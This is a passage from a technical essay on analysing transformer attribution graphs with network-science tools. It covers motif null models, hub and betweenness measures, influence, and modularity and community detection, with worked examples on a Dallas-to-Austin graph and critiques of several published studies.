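Like the cycles noted in the discussion of null models, the two-way edges suggest that the randomised graphs include edges that don't run from earlier to later layers. A pattern can be depleted only if the randomised graphs contain it, and graphs whose edges all run forward contain no two-way edges. The chain score is independent evidence of the same problem. The graph for a prompt asking how to make a bomb has z-scores of +19.0 for loops and +7.9 for chains, but with a forward-only null model the chain score would be −19.0.

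Most likely, the rewiring kept the degrees but let edges run backwards. The tool, circuit-motifs, is open source, so reading the code would show what went wrong. The original method of Milo and colleagues would not have produced these scores either. For three-node patterns, it keeps each node's number of two-way edges, so if the real graph has no two-way edges, the randomised versions have none.

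A null model with backward edges is enough to produce the reported pattern from random wiring. Take a large, sparse graph of $n$ nodes in which each forward pair has an edge with a small probability $q$. Give the nodes positions from 0 for the first to 1 for the last. Nodes near the start have many outgoing edges and nodes near the end have many incoming ones, so a null model that keeps the degrees but ignores the order joins position $x$ to position $y$ with probability $2q(1-x)y$. The expected number of feedforward loops is then

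$$n^3 (2q)^3 \int_0^1 (1-x)^2\,dx \int_0^1 y(1-y)\,dy \int_0^1 w^2\,dw = \tfrac{4}{27}\, q^3 n^3$$

where $x$, $y$ and $w$ are the positions of the loop's first, middle and last nodes. The random forward graph itself has about $\tfrac{1}{6} q^3 n^3$ loops, which is an eighth more. It also has slightly more chains than the null model and no cycles or two-way edges at all. A graph with no organisation beyond its order would therefore show enriched loops, enriched chains and depletion of everything that runs backwards. The study reports broadly this pattern, although the three arrangements with more than one two-way edge were depleted in only 64% to 94% of graphs, depending on the arrangement.

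The write-up's second error is describing 021C as a pattern in which one node sends to two others, which is the fan-out, 021D. It is therefore somewhat unclear which pattern scored +19.8, but neither could have a positive score alongside +25.7 for loops if edges only ran forwards.

LessWrong, a forum where many interpretability researchers post, automatically rejected the write-up under its rule against work that relies heavily on language models. Such a filter can make mistakes, and the rejection is not evidence against the numbers. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, featured circuit-motifs among Neuronpedia's community projects and welcomed the borrowing from another field, but being featured in a newsletter does not verify the statistics.

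So the study is very weak evidence that attribution graphs have more feedforward loops than expected by chance, though a comparison with a correct null model might still show an excess. The tool may be useful for counting patterns once someone fixes the rewiring. The study's normalised profiles have the same problem as its z-scores. At the average scores, the five patterns with two-way edges contribute more to the length of the profile than loops and chains combined. This affects any claim that graphs from different tasks have similar profiles.

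### The Dallas graph as a cascade

Kenney also ranked the individual loops in a Dallas graph by weight, which does not depend on the null model. Six of the top twelve loops appear in the write-up as a three-stage cascade:

- **Grounding, layers 1 and 2.** Three loops start at the tokens for "state", "capital" and "Dallas". In each, the token feeds a feature in layer 1 and another in layer 2, and the first feature also feeds the second.
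- **Entity resolution, layers 10 to 16.** One loop runs from an "Austin/Texas" feature in layer 10 to "say Austin" features in layers 15 and 16.
- **Output competition, layers 14 to 16.** Two loops start at "say a capital" in layer 14. One leads to "Austin" features and the other continues the general idea of a capital.

This is a reasonable summary of some strong connections, and it agrees with the hand-made graph on the main concepts. But calling the loops a "cascade" overstates what they add. None of the six contains an edge from layers 1 and 2 to layer 10, so they all miss the step from Dallas to Texas, which makes this a two-step question. The second and third stages also end in the same layers. Any set of loops in a forward graph can be sorted from early to late, so their sequence is not a finding about the model.

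The strongest loop in the graph, with a weight of 46.3, only connects the word "state" to two early features. The loop from "Austin/Texas" to "say Austin", which the write-up calls the critical reasoning step, has the lowest weight of the six, at 6.8. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues warned that a large share of the features and edges in a typical graph are "boring", meaning they do something necessary but obvious. An automatic ranking by weight will often put such boring loops first.

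### Why the residual stream produces loops

Transformers would produce feedforward loops on almost any task, because what a feature writes to the residual stream stays there. Suppose feature A writes a vector, and feature B in a later layer reads some of it and writes another vector. Feature C, in a still later layer, reads the sum of everything written so far, so it receives input from B and also directly from A. The direct edge is missing only if the vector A wrote is exactly perpendicular to the direction C reads, or if contributions cancel exactly, and neither is likely with learned vectors. Attention carries the same effect to later tokens, since softmax can make attention weights small but not zero.

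Before pruning, then, nearly every permitted edge exists, and nearly any three features in different layers at the same token form a loop. With 20 active features in each of ten layers, a single token would have

$$\binom{10}{3} \times 20^3 = 960{,}000$$

feedforward loops, whether the model was recalling a capital or adding two numbers. The count depends only on how many features are active in each layer.

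The number of loops in a pruned graph depends on which edges are strong enough to survive. Similar features in neighbouring layers make loops likely here too. If "say Austin" features in layers 15 and 16 read nearly the same direction, a "Texas" feature that strongly affects one will usually affect the other. If the layer 15 feature also feeds the layer 16 feature, the three form a loop. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues often found the same feature active on many neighbouring tokens, with similar incoming and outgoing edges each time. Each copy can take part in its own loops, which adds to the total.

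The choice of method can determine whether a graph has loops at all. The adjacent-layer graphs of Kamath and colleagues, for example, cannot contain any. Kenney's study includes a smaller example, with 21 prompts traced in Claude Haiku using both cross-layer and per-layer transcoders. Loops had the highest profile score in all 21 per-layer graphs, but chains narrowly led in 13 of the cross-layer graphs. The null model was faulty in both cases, so the scores themselves mean little, but the transcoder probably caused the difference because the prompts and the model were the same.

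### Coherent and incoherent loops

Edge signs could make feedforward loops more informative. A loop is coherent if its direct and indirect paths push the target in the same direction, and incoherent if they oppose each other. A loop with edges A→B, B→C and A→C is coherent when the product of the three edge signs is positive, which is true for four of the eight possible sign combinations.

Milo and colleagues suggested that a feedforward loop in a biological network could switch on its output only when the input signal persists, and switch it off quickly when the input stops. This works because the signal takes longer to arrive by the indirect path. A transformer computes each feature at a given token once, after all its inputs are available, so a feedforward loop in an attribution graph can't filter out brief signals this way.

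The loop could still require both paths to be active, if neither was strong enough alone to push the target over its threshold. We can check this from the loop's weights, but not from its shape alone. In the earlier example, "say Austin" had a total input of 4.5, including 3 from "Texas" and 0.5 from "Dallas", and a threshold of 1. Without the indirect path through "Texas", the total would be 1.5, and without the direct edge from "Dallas", it would be 4. The feature would be active either way, so this loop provides redundancy rather than requiring both paths.

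Incoherent loops are more interesting because they suggest that the model is limiting or correcting something. One of the six loops in Kenney's cascade is incoherent, because "say a capital" in layer 14 promotes a feature in layer 16 through layer 15 but suppresses it directly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues also describe late features that are active just before a particular token and make that token less likely. They found one for "Austin" and suspect that such features regulate confidence, but are unsure of their exact role. If "Texas" promotes both "Austin" and a feature that suppresses "Austin", they form an incoherent loop. A signed census could show how often incoherent loops occur and whether they are more common on some tasks than on others.

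Such a census would have to keep both signs in one graph, because absolute values make every loop look coherent and separate positive and negative graphs break up any loop with mixed signs. It would also need its own null model, since most loops will be coherent by chance if most edges are positive. If each edge is positive with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected share of coherent loops is

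$$\frac{1 + (2p-1)^3}{2}$$

With 80% positive edges, this is about 61%. A simple test would keep the wiring and shuffle the signs among the edges, perhaps only among edges that connect the same two layers. Because no edge moves, none can end up running backwards, which was the problem that spoiled the census of 99 graphs.

The signs of the edges are less certain than the wiring, because the main validation by Ameisen and colleagues compared absolute effects, and attribution graphs leave out negative edges into inactive features. Researchers can still test the signs in a loop by ablating a feature. If A promotes C directly and also promotes B, which suppresses C, then ablating B should make C more active. If all three edges are positive, ablating B should make C less active.

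## Hubs and bottlenecks

A triad census treats every node alike, but network scientists also rank individual nodes to find hubs, which have unusually many connections, and bottlenecks, which many paths have to pass through. A good ranking would help readers of an attribution graph decide which of several hundred features to look up first. However, the many ranking methods give different results, even on a graph with six nodes.

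### Measures of a node's position

Degree counts a node's edges. A feature with a high in-degree combines many earlier pieces of information, and one with a high out-degree contributes to many later features. Strength is the sum of the edges' weights. In-strength adds little information in an attribution graph. If the weights are signed, it equals the feature's pre-activation, apart from any bias. If they are shares of the feature's total input, it is always one.

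Betweenness counts the shortest paths that run through a node $v$:

$$b_v = \sum_{s,t \neq v} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

For each pair of other nodes $s$ and $t$, $\sigma_{st}$ counts all the shortest paths leading from the first to the second, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ counts only the ones that include $v$. A feature with high betweenness could be a bottleneck. But the measure suits networks where traffic takes the shortest route, whereas a transformer adds up the effects along all routes.

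The participation coefficient requires a division of the graph into communities. If $k_v$ is the degree of node $v$ and $k_{vc}$ is the number of its edges that lead to community $c$, then

$$P_v = 1 - \sum_c \left(\frac{k_{vc}}{k_v}\right)^2$$

A node's participation coefficient is 0 if all its edges lead to one community, and it rises as the edges spread across more communities. In an attribution graph, a feature with a high coefficient might combine separate lines of computation, such as finding the state and preparing to name a capital.

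The rich-club ratio describes the hubs as a group. It takes the $N_{>k}$ nodes with degree above $k$, counts the $E_{>k}$ edges among them, and compares their density with the average in randomised graphs that keep every node's degree:

$$\phi(k) = \frac{2E_{>k}}{N_{>k}(N_{>k}-1)}, \qquad \phi_{norm}(k) = \frac{\phi(k)}{\phi_{rand}(k)}$$

A ratio above 1 means that hubs connect to each other more than expected from their degrees. *A Path Already Walked* suggests that in a transformer this could reflect redundancy, with important components able to substitute for each other.

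### Six nodes, several rankings

The seven-edge Dallas graph shows how much the measures differ. In the table, each feature's activation equals its total input, and the last row shows how much of its total input of 10 the output would lose if that feature were switched off.

| Measure | Texas | say a capital | say Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-degree | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Out-strength | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Betweenness, ignoring weights | 2 | 2 | 0 |
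| Betweenness, strongest paths | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Activation | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Direct edge to the output | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Influence | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Output lost | 5.5 | 4.5 | 6 |

"Say Austin" has the highest influence but a betweenness of zero, because "Texas" and "say a capital" both have direct edges to the output. Each of those two features lies on two shortest paths, one from its own token to "say Austin" and one from its own token to the output. If stronger edges count as shorter, the shortest path from "Texas" to the output runs through "say Austin", and all three features have the same betweenness.

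Influence is the only measure in the table that ranks the features in the same order as the last row, and in this graph it equals the share of the output that would be lost. Without "Texas", the output loses the direct edge of 1. The input to "say Austin" also falls from 4 to 1, so its contribution to the output falls from 6 to 1.5. The output loses 5.5 out of 10 in total. The match is exact because every weight is positive and no feature drops below its threshold. If "say Austin" had a threshold of 2, removing "Texas" would switch it off and the output would lose 7, more than it loses when "say Austin" itself is removed.

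A node's participation coefficient depends on how the analyst groups the nodes. Suppose one group contains "Dallas" and "Texas", a second contains "capital" and "say a capital", and a third contains "say Austin" and the output. "Say Austin" scores 0.67 because its three edges lead to three different groups, and "Texas" scores 0.44. Merging the first and third groups lowers the score for "Texas" to 0.

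The graph has no rich club, even though five of the six possible edges exist among its four nodes with three edges each. The other two nodes are tokens, which have one outgoing edge each and no incoming ones, so any rewiring that keeps the degrees leaves five edges among the same four nodes. The rich-club ratio is therefore exactly 1. *How Rich is the Rich-Club?* (2026) pairs this ratio with an enrichment coefficient, which compares the average number of connections within the core to the average in the whole network. The core averages 2.5 and the whole graph 2.3, so the graph has enrichment without a rich club. The paper finds that real networks can have either property without the other, and calls the combination of both a "Super Rich-Club".

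### Which measure predicts causal importance

Influence also did best on real graphs in an ablation test by Ameisen and colleagues on 20 prompts, with a feature's direct edge to the output second and its activation last. They measured each ablation's effect by the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the ablation, and correlated the logarithm of this effect with the logarithm of each measure. They repeated the test with the ablation applied over different ranges of layers.

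This supports using influence to decide which features to examine first. It is also evidence against using in-strength, which is nearly the same as activation. But the test did not include degree or betweenness, so it doesn't show whether either would add anything to influence. It also removed one feature at a time, and a concept may be spread over several. In one acronym example, the supernode for starting with D contained six features, and the one for placing an A in the second position contained one. Suppressing that one feature at normal strength barely affected the answer, and a clear effect required five times that strength.

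Where a feature's connections lead may matter more than how many it has. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that are both active on the word "green" when a model has to name the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing. The first feature connects to later features for naming colours, and the second to features for writing numerical colour codes. In a small preliminary test, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked similar-looking features in ten groups, each with only one feature that changed the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only texts on which each feature was active. Also giving it each feature's main downstream connections, which a count would not identify, improved the score to 0.381.

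### Hubs in a single-cell model

The most detailed study of feature hubs, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026), examines Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells. Geneformer's tokens are genes, so the results may not carry over to language models.

Kendiukhov ablated each of 4,065 sparse autoencoder features in layer 5, in 20 cells, and measured the effect on features in layers 6, 11 and 17. An effect counted as an edge if it was consistent across cells and larger than half a standard deviation, and 1,393,850 did. Edges measured this way include indirect effects, unlike those in an attribution graph. The median feature had 284 outgoing edges and the largest hub had 2,138. Seventy-two features, or 1.8%, had more than 1,000.

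This distribution is skewed but light-tailed, although Kendiukhov calls it heavy-tailed and compares it to scale-free networks, in which a few nodes can have hundreds of times as many connections as most others. The largest hub has only about 7.5 times as many edges as the median feature, and the 72 hubs together have 6 to 7% of all edges. The usual benchmark for a heavy tail is the exponential distribution. With the same average of 343 edges, an exponential distribution would put about 220 features above 1,000, three times as many as Kendiukhov found.

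The number of hubs also depends on the measurement. An earlier study by Kendiukhov traced 30 features from the same layer, chosen because their biological role was well known, across 12 later layers and 200 cells. Those features averaged 1,737 edges, so with a hub cutoff of 1,000 edges, the average feature would have counted as a hub.

Each edge comes from an ablation, so a hub is by definition a feature whose removal changes many later features. Kendiukhov suggests, by analogy with proteins, that the model may be fragile if someone targets the hubs, but did not remove them as a group or measure how removing them affects the model's output. The study also has no null model. In another of its experiments, removing three related features together had only about 59% of the sum of their separate effects. If the hubs overlap in the same way, removing all 72 would do less damage than their edge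 counts suggest.

Eight of the top 20 hubs (40%) had no known biological role. That share is unremarkable, since about 46% of all the features had none. Kendiukhov nevertheless presents it as evidence that researchers overlook important features when they study only labelled ones.

### Hubs in language models

No published study appears to report the degree distribution of a language model's attribution graphs or to test them for a rich club. *A Path Already Walked* proposes such a test, which fails if the ratio is 1 or less, or if the hubs overlap no more than chance with components independently identified as important. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the density, clustering and path lengths of circuits in five Pythia models, but these averages can't show whether a few nodes hold most of the edges. Density fell from 0.150 in the smallest model to 0.036 in the largest, so a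 fixed cutoff for hubs wouldn't be comparable across models.

The nearest causal test, in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* by Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), uses a different kind of network, which connects neurons according to how strongly their activity correlates over the tokens of a text. Neurons here are the individual entries of the vector that a layer passes on, not the units inside an MLP. The researchers picked the 50 neurons with the highest average degree in each of two Qwen2.5 models, and nearly 40 of them were hubs on every text.

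They then set 1% of the middle-layer neurons to zero in five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Removing the neurons with the highest degree lowered accuracy by 45% in the smallest model and 70% in the largest. Removing the most active neurons lowered accuracy less in every model, but still by at least 20%, and removing random neurons lowered it by less than 1%.

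These hubs clearly matter, and degree predicted damage better than activation did. But the edges here are correlations, which have no direction and can arise when two neurons respond to the same thing. Identifying neurons that are hubs on every text also does little to explain how the model answered a particular question.

### Hubs that the method creates

The same problem can affect attribution graphs, because some features are active on a large share of all tokens. Such a feature will appear in most graphs, often at many tokens, and can have many connections. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied sparse autoencoder features active on more than 10% of tokens and concluded that they reflect something real in the model. When they removed these features' directions from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder, very few such features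 reappeared. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect.

Many of the frequent features had identifiable roles, such as tracking position in a sentence, marking parts of speech or promoting all words with a certain first letter. Such a hub is therefore real but may have little to do with the prompt. Tracing unrelated prompts would show whether it is a hub for them too. Attribution graphs could understate the importance of other frequent features. Sun and colleagues found some that regulate how confident the model's prediction is, partly by changing the normalisation of the residual stream. Attribution graphs hold normalisation fixed, so they leave out that part of the effect.

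Certain tokens also attract many connections. *Do Large Language Models Play Six Degrees of Separation?* (2026) notes that in graphs built from attention patterns, connections concentrate on "sink" tokens, which receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. In GPT-2, the vector at the first token is unusually long. To handle this, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues put an end-of-text marker before each prompt and excluded it from the attribution.

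Error nodes can also look like hubs, and pruning the graph may make them larger. To score a pruned graph, Lindsey and colleagues add each removed feature's output to the error node at the same layer and token.

A node's place in the forward order also affects whether it looks like a hub. If 20,000 edges join 400 nodes at random, all pointing forwards, the first node will have about 100 outgoing edges, the 200th about 50 and the last none. Early features will therefore look like hubs by out-degree and late ones by in-degree. Raw strength tends to favour late features, because in many models the residual stream's norm grows from layer to layer and later layers write larger vectors. Comparing each feature only with others in its layer would remove much of this bias. A test for hubs also needs a null model that keeps only the density of edges between layers. The configuration model is suitable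 for testing for a rich club, but it keeps every node's degree and so reproduces every hub exactly.

The choice of transcoder can determine whether a graph has a chain or a hub. The per-layer graph spreads connections along the seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. When a cross-layer transcoder replaces that chain with features in layer 1, those connections are concentrated on the layer 1 features.

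Pruning has the most direct effect, because it removes whatever does not contribute to the output. A feature that contributes to hundreds of later features will lose most of its edges if few of those features affect the answer. Some selection happens before pruning. Hanna and Ameisen traced back only from the 7,500 most influential features, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) keeps the top 4,096 before pruning to 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence. Edges into influential nodes are also more likely to survive, so degree and influence will tend to be correlated in a pruned graph even if they weren't in the full one.

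Pruning can create bottlenecks in the same way. In a graph with a single output, a node with an influence of 1 is a strict bottleneck, because every path back from the output passes through it. No feature in the full Dallas graph had an influence of 1, but "Texas" did after pruning removed "say a capital", even though the model had not changed.

A fair test of hubs would compare the damage from ablating them in the original model with the damage from ablating features in the same layers that have similar influence and activation but fewer connections. If ablating the hubs did no more damage, their degree would add no information beyond their influence.

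## Communities and groups of features

The participation coefficient of "Texas" fell from 0.44 to 0 when two groups in the Dallas graph were merged, so that measure depends heavily on how the analyst divides the graph. Network scientists usually use an algorithm to find communities, or densely connected groups. People who read attribution graphs group features into supernodes by hand, according to the features' roles. The two approaches can give almost opposite results on the same graph.

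### Scoring a division

Modularity is the share of edge weight inside groups minus the share expected by chance. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), a study of the connections between attention heads in GPT-2, gives the usual formula for a graph with weights but no directions:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2W}\sum_{i,j}\left(w_{ij}-\frac{s_i s_j}{2W}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, $s_i$ is the strength of node $i$ and $W$ is the total weight of all edges. The last factor is 1 if the two nodes are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The term $s_i s_j / 2W$ is the average weight between the two nodes under a weighted, undirected version of the configuration model. Adding up the terms one group at a time gives a version that is easier to use by hand:

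$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{W_c}{W}-\left(\frac{S_c}{2W}\right)^2\right]$$

where $W_c$ is the weight inside group $c$ and $S_c$ is the total strength of its nodes. If the graph has no weights, every edge counts as 1. Putting all the nodes in one group always scores 0.

Take the seven-edge Dallas graph without its weights, and put "Dallas" and "Texas" in one group and the other four nodes in another. Five of the seven edges lie inside a group, and the groups have 4 and 10 of the 14 edge ends:

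$$Q = \tfrac{5}{7}-\left(\tfrac{4}{14}\right)^2-\left(\tfrac{10}{14}\right)^2 \approx 0.122$$

Grouping "capital" with "say a capital" and leaving the other four together scores exactly the same, and no other division scores higher. The two divisions differ in whether they group the answer with the state or with the capital, and the unweighted graph has no information for choosing between them.

The weights favour three groups, which match the steps of the reasoning: "Dallas" and "Texas" find the state, "capital" and "say a capital" prepare to name a capital, and "say Austin" and the output give the answer. These groups contain 13 of the 21 units of weight, so

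$$Q = \tfrac{13}{21}-\left(\tfrac{12}{42}\right)^2-\left(\tfrac{10}{42}\right)^2-\left(\tfrac{20}{42}\right)^2 \approx 0.254$$

A directed version compares each edge with the outgoing strength of its source and the incoming strength of its target:

$$Q_{dir} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i,j}\left(w_{i\to j}-\frac{s_i^{out}s_j^{in}}{W}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

The table scores the same three divisions in five ways. "Shares" are the normalised weights used to calculate influence.

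| Version | State nodes apart from the rest | Capital nodes apart from the rest | Three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected, no weights | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.082 |
| Undirected, weights | 0.218 | 0.172 | 0.254 |
| Undirected, shares | 0.246 | 0.297 | 0.316 |
| Directed, no weights | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.204 |
| Directed, weights | 0.236 | 0.190 | 0.308 |

The best modularity score for the same graph ranges from 0.122 to 0.316 depending on how it is prepared, so scores from different studies are comparable only if the researchers prepared their graphs in the same way. Changing weights to shares also changes which division ranks second. *Router Prior Bias* (2026), which looks for communities among the specialised subnetworks of language models, leaves its weights unnormalised because normalising would change the modularity.

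These versions all need non-negative weights. Taking the absolute value of each weight makes a strong negative edge favor putting two nodes in the same community, just as a positive one does, so a feature can be grouped with the features it suppresses.

### Searching for the best division

There are 203 ways to divide six nodes into groups, few enough to check them all. With 400 nodes, checking every division is impossible, so programs search for a good one without any guarantee of finding the best.

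The most common search method is the Louvain algorithm. It starts with every node in its own group, then visits the nodes one at a time and moves each to whichever neighbouring group raises $Q$ the most. When no move helps, it merges each group into a single node, keeps the total weights between groups as edges, and starts again. Merging two groups $a$ and $b$ with weight $w_{ab}$ between them changes the score by

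$$\Delta Q = \frac{w_{ab}}{W}-\frac{S_a S_b}{2W^2}$$

In the weighted Dallas graph, joining "Dallas" to "Texas" adds 0.154 to the score, joining "capital" to "say a capital" adds 0.119, and joining "say Austin" to the output adds 0.172. Any further merger lowers the score, so the search stops at three groups. Without weights, the same three pairs form, but merging the "say Austin" pair with the "Texas" pair then raises the score as much as merging it with the "capital" pair, so the result depends on the order in which the program visits the nodes.

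Louvain can produce a group whose parts aren't connected to each other. This happens when the node that connected them moves to another group. The Leiden algorithm prevents this by adding a step that splits each group into well-connected pieces before merging. In practice the difference may be small. *ATLAS* (2025), a method that uses communities to help classify the nodes of a network, kept 95% of the benefit of using communities, on average, after switching from Louvain to Leiden.

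Near-ties are a bigger problem, because large graphs usually have many different divisions with almost the same score. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports ten Louvain runs with different random seeds on one graph of 133 attention heads. Nine runs found five communities and one found six, with modularity between 0.264 and 0.285. The first run's division had an average similarity of 0.84 to the others, and the lowest was 0.67, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) deals with this by running Louvain 100 times and grouping the nodes that usually end up together. This makes the result more stable, but it can't correct a bias that all the runs share.

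One such bias is the resolution limit, which means that modularity can miss small communities in a large graph. In an unweighted graph with $m$ edges, merging two groups with total degrees $S_a$ and $S_b$ raises the score whenever more than $S_a S_b / 2m$ edges connect them. This threshold falls as the graph grows, even if nothing near the two groups has changed.

Supernodes are small enough for this to matter. Patel and colleagues counted an average of about five features per supernode on 15 graphs with hand-made supernodes. In a heavily pruned graph with, for example, 400 nodes and 1,000 edges, the average node has five edges. Two groups of five average features would then have 25 edge ends each, and the threshold would be 25 × 25 / 2,000, or about 0.3. A single edge between the groups would merge them, however densely connected each was inside.

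Analysts can adjust the limit with a resolution parameter $\gamma$, which multiplies the second term of the formula. Higher values give more groups of smaller size. For the unweighted Dallas graph, raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 1.2 changes the best division from two groups to the three that match the reasoning. But an analyst who tries several values and keeps the one that gives the most sensible groups has used prior knowledge of the answer. *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI* (2025) recommends analysing several resolutions together, and *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) does so with neurons that are active together over many prompts.

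### How much modularity to expect by chance

A positive modularity score doesn't show that a graph has communities. The formula corrects for chance in one fixed division, but the search picks the best of a huge number of divisions, and even in a random graph some of them will score well by luck. A fair test compares the score with the best score from each of many randomised graphs.

The randomised graphs have to keep the forward order for the same reason as with feedforward loops. If a large random graph whose edges all point forwards is divided into an early half and a late half, half of its edges lie within one of the two halves. The expected share under the directed modularity formula is only 37.5%, because its null model includes backward edges. The division therefore scores 0.125, though the graph has no organisation beyond its order. The undirected formula gives it a score of 0. Neither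 formula accounts for layers and token positions. Features on different tokens can affect each other only through attention heads, so an algorithm may find one community per token.

Most of the Dallas graph's apparent structure disappears under a strict null model. If the model keeps every node's degrees and puts "Texas" and "say a capital" in the same layer, with no edge between them, only two unweighted graphs are possible. One is the real graph. In the other, "Dallas" feeds "say a capital" and "capital" feeds "Texas". Both have a maximum modularity of 0.122, so the real graph is no more modular than expected under this null model.

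The null model can also replace the expected term in the formula. Ten divisions then share the top score of 0.143, including all three in the table. All ten put "Dallas" with "Texas" and "capital" with "say a capital", with the two pairs in separate groups. The placement of "say Austin" and the output doesn't affect the score, because the degrees and layers fully determine their connections, so the score depends only on which token feeds which feature.

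### The published values for language tasks

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports modularity for circuits from three language tasks. The method builds an attribution graph from transcoder features and groups the features by spectral clustering, which looks for divisions with little edge weight between groups. It repeats the grouping to get coarser and coarser graphs. A separate neural network then predicts which groups belong to the circuit, and ablations test the result.

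| Task | Model | Nodes | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Pythia-2.8B | 234 | 0.78 |
| Factual questions | Llama-7B | 312 | 0.74 |
| Factual questions | Llama-70B | 489 | 0.69 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | GPT-2 Large | 312 | 0.72 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | Pythia-2.8B | 423 | 0.68 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | Llama-7B | 487 | 0.65 |
| Common-sense sentence completion | GPT-2 Large | 456 | 0.61 |
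| Common-sense sentence completion | Pythia-2.8B | 612 | 0.58 |
| Common-sense sentence completion | Llama-7B | 734 | 0.55 |

Uddin and colleagues conclude that factual recall is the most modular, which fits earlier evidence that models store facts in specific places. But they define modularity as the ratio of edge weight within modules to edge weight between them, which differs from the formula above. On their definition, a value of 0.78 means only 44% of the weight is inside modules, and 0.55 means 35%, so most of the weight in every circuit runs between modules. They may have meant the share of weight inside modules, but that share is hard to interpret without the number of modules, which they don't report. Two equal modules would contain about half the weight by chance, and ten would contain about a tenth.

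The modularity values also have no null model for comparison. Modularity tends to fall as circuits get larger, with a rank correlation of about −0.88 between number of nodes and modularity across the nine circuits. The tasks do keep the same order in three circuits of similar size (456 to 489 nodes), with modularities of 0.61, 0.65 and 0.69, but these circuits come from three different models, so both task and model vary.

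The paper's modularity values are not good evidence that tasks differ in modularity. The paper states that language tasks are less modular than algorithmic ones such as modular arithmetic, but reports no modularity for the algorithmic tasks. It also attributes the method's speed to the hierarchy, although its table of variants shows the method taking only 0.3 times as long without it. The code is available only on request, and confidence intervals across runs are left to future work.

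### Wiring and role

Even a perfect search with the right null model would not find supernodes, because features with the same role don't have to be connected to each other. For example, if each of five "Texas" features feeds all four "say Austin" features, and each of five "capital" features feeds all four "say a capital" features, the graph has 40 edges, none of which joins two features with the same role. Dividing this graph into its two routes scores 0.5. Dividing it into the four roles scores −0.25, which is lower than the score of 0 for leaving it undivided.

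Features in the same layer can never share an edge, so it is not unusual for a supernode's features to have no edges between them. Communities are more likely to correspond to routes through the graph, while supernodes are steps along a route. The six-node example does not show this difference because each of its nodes is already a supernode.

Ameisen and colleagues chose their supernodes by what mattered for each prompt. In the acronym example that ends in "DAG", three features active on "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts. They form one supernode because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three promote the same later features. In other graphs, the researchers grouped features that are active in similar contexts or that promote similar tokens. They also included features with several meanings if one of those meanings was relevant. For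 example, one feature in their "Michael Jordan" group is more active on the word "synergy" than on the athlete's name.

They generally wanted the features in a group to promote each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction. Whether features promote each other depends on the edges between them, so supernodes and communities can overlap when the features are in different layers. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering features by their decoder vectors or by the graph's adjacency matrix, the table of all its edge weights, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. They acknowledge that grouping by hand takes a lot of work and probably loses information. It also makes prompts hard to compare, since a different subset of similar features may be active on each one.

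### Clustering by causes and effects

*ADAG*, an automated pipeline from April 2026, groups features by what activates them and how they affect the output. The experiments use the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as features, though the method would also work with transcoders. For each prompt, a neuron gets an attribution profile with two lists: one gives each prompt token's contribution to the neuron's activation, and the other gives the neuron's contribution to the score of each likely next token. These lists include indirect effects, so they can describe a neuron whose influence appears many tokens later.

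The similarity between neurons $i$ and $j$ combines both lists:

$$S_{ij}=\frac{1}{|C_{ij}|}\sum_{c\in C_{ij}}\frac{2\,a_{ij}^{(c)}\,b_{ij}^{(c)}}{a_{ij}^{(c)}+b_{ij}^{(c)}}$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the set of prompts for which both neurons are in the circuit, $a$ is the cosine similarity of their input lists, and $b$ is that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero. The fraction is a harmonic mean, which is high only if both similarities are high. Two neurons that respond to the same word but push the answer in opposite directions get a similarity of zero, whereas with an ordinary average they might still have ended up in the same group. Spectral clustering then divides the neurons into groups, and the researchers choose the number of groups by hand.

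The pipeline's developers compared several clustering methods on 64 groups of neurons from questions about state capitals:

| Method | Variation in group size | Silhouette score | Pairs with opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ADAG*'s method | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| K-means | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| Ward's method | 5.18 | −0.05 | 12.4% |
| Spectral clustering of the joined lists | 7.12 | −0.18 | 22.5% |

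The silhouette score compares how similar neurons are within and between groups, and has a maximum of 1. A score of 0.19 means the groups overlap a good deal. The score is based on the same profiles as the clustering, so it isn't independent evidence that the groups are right.

Ablations give more independent evidence. Llama normally assigns "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" changed the top answer to "Texas", at 93.4%, which is consistent with the model identifying the state but not going on to its capital. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. For 22 of the 25 groups in this circuit, ablation changed the probability of "Austin" by less than 2.5 percentage points.

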